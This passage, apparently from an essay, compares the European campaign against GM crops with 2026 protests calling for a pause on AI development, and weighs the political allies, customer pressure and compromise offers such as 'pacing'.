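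Some but not all of the conditions that helped these campaigners now exist for AI. Harrison identified most of the conditions in the table, but the AI column includes events since his study.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A worried public | Many people opposed GM food before the campaign peaked | Most Americans think AI is developing too fast |
| Shocking events | Mad cow disease, the first GM crops and Dolly | The break-ins and Coxon's warning |
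| Coverage of small protests | Stunts by a few activists made the news | So have protests by a few dozen people |
| Allies in power | Sympathetic parties sat in several governments | Sympathetic politicians exist, but the British government and the US president oppose a ban |
| Pressure from customers | Supermarkets feared losing shoppers | Many users pay nothing, and companies invest for the long term |
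| A small group that can block progress | Five countries could stop approvals for the whole EU | No group of smaller countries can stop training in America or China |

Harrison concluded that AI protests were unlikely to bring about a pause soon, mainly because they lacked political allies. They have more allies now than in 2023, as the British and American bills show. His other main uncertainty was whether a shocking event would occur, and one has occurred since. The GM campaigners waited about a year after March 1996 for the first national bans and more than three years for the moratorium, so the lack of a law by November 2026 doesn't mean the AI protesters have failed.

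The last two differences in the table are harder to overcome. Shoppers could easily refuse GM food because it was barely cheaper than ordinary food and no better. Many people would lose something useful if they stopped using AI. A pause on new models would avoid this problem because people could keep using existing ones, but it would also give customers nothing to boycott. Harrison thought the United States could impose a pause alone through its control of advanced chips, which would make one government far more important to AI protesters than any single government was to the GM campaign.

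GM opponents also mostly wanted GM crops kept off European fields and plates, which was a narrower aim than a worldwide AI pause. A supermarket or a minister could grant part of this straight away, and each success made the next one easier. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. This was a victory for people worried about European food, even though the technology spread elsewhere. People who fear extinction from AI would gain almost nothing if companies moved their training from London to Texas.

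Supporters of GM crops eventually ended the moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the EU resumed approvals in 2004 under its new rules. European farms kept feeding their animals imported GM soya. But most shoppers still didn't want GM food, so supermarkets saw no reason to stock it and farmers had little reason to grow it. The GM campaign had a more lasting effect than the freeze because it had changed what companies thought they could sell.

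AI companies and governments can respond to a demand for a pause by offering something less, much as Reagan offered arms reductions. "Pacing" AI development is one such offer, and Trump's proposal that companies should police themselves is a much weaker one. Miotti has rejected pacing because it would only delay superintelligence. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race might find it harder to reject, since a verified slowdown by every company would be a large step towards what they want. They could judge an offer by asking who would check compliance, whether it covers every leading company, and what must happen before training can return to full speed.
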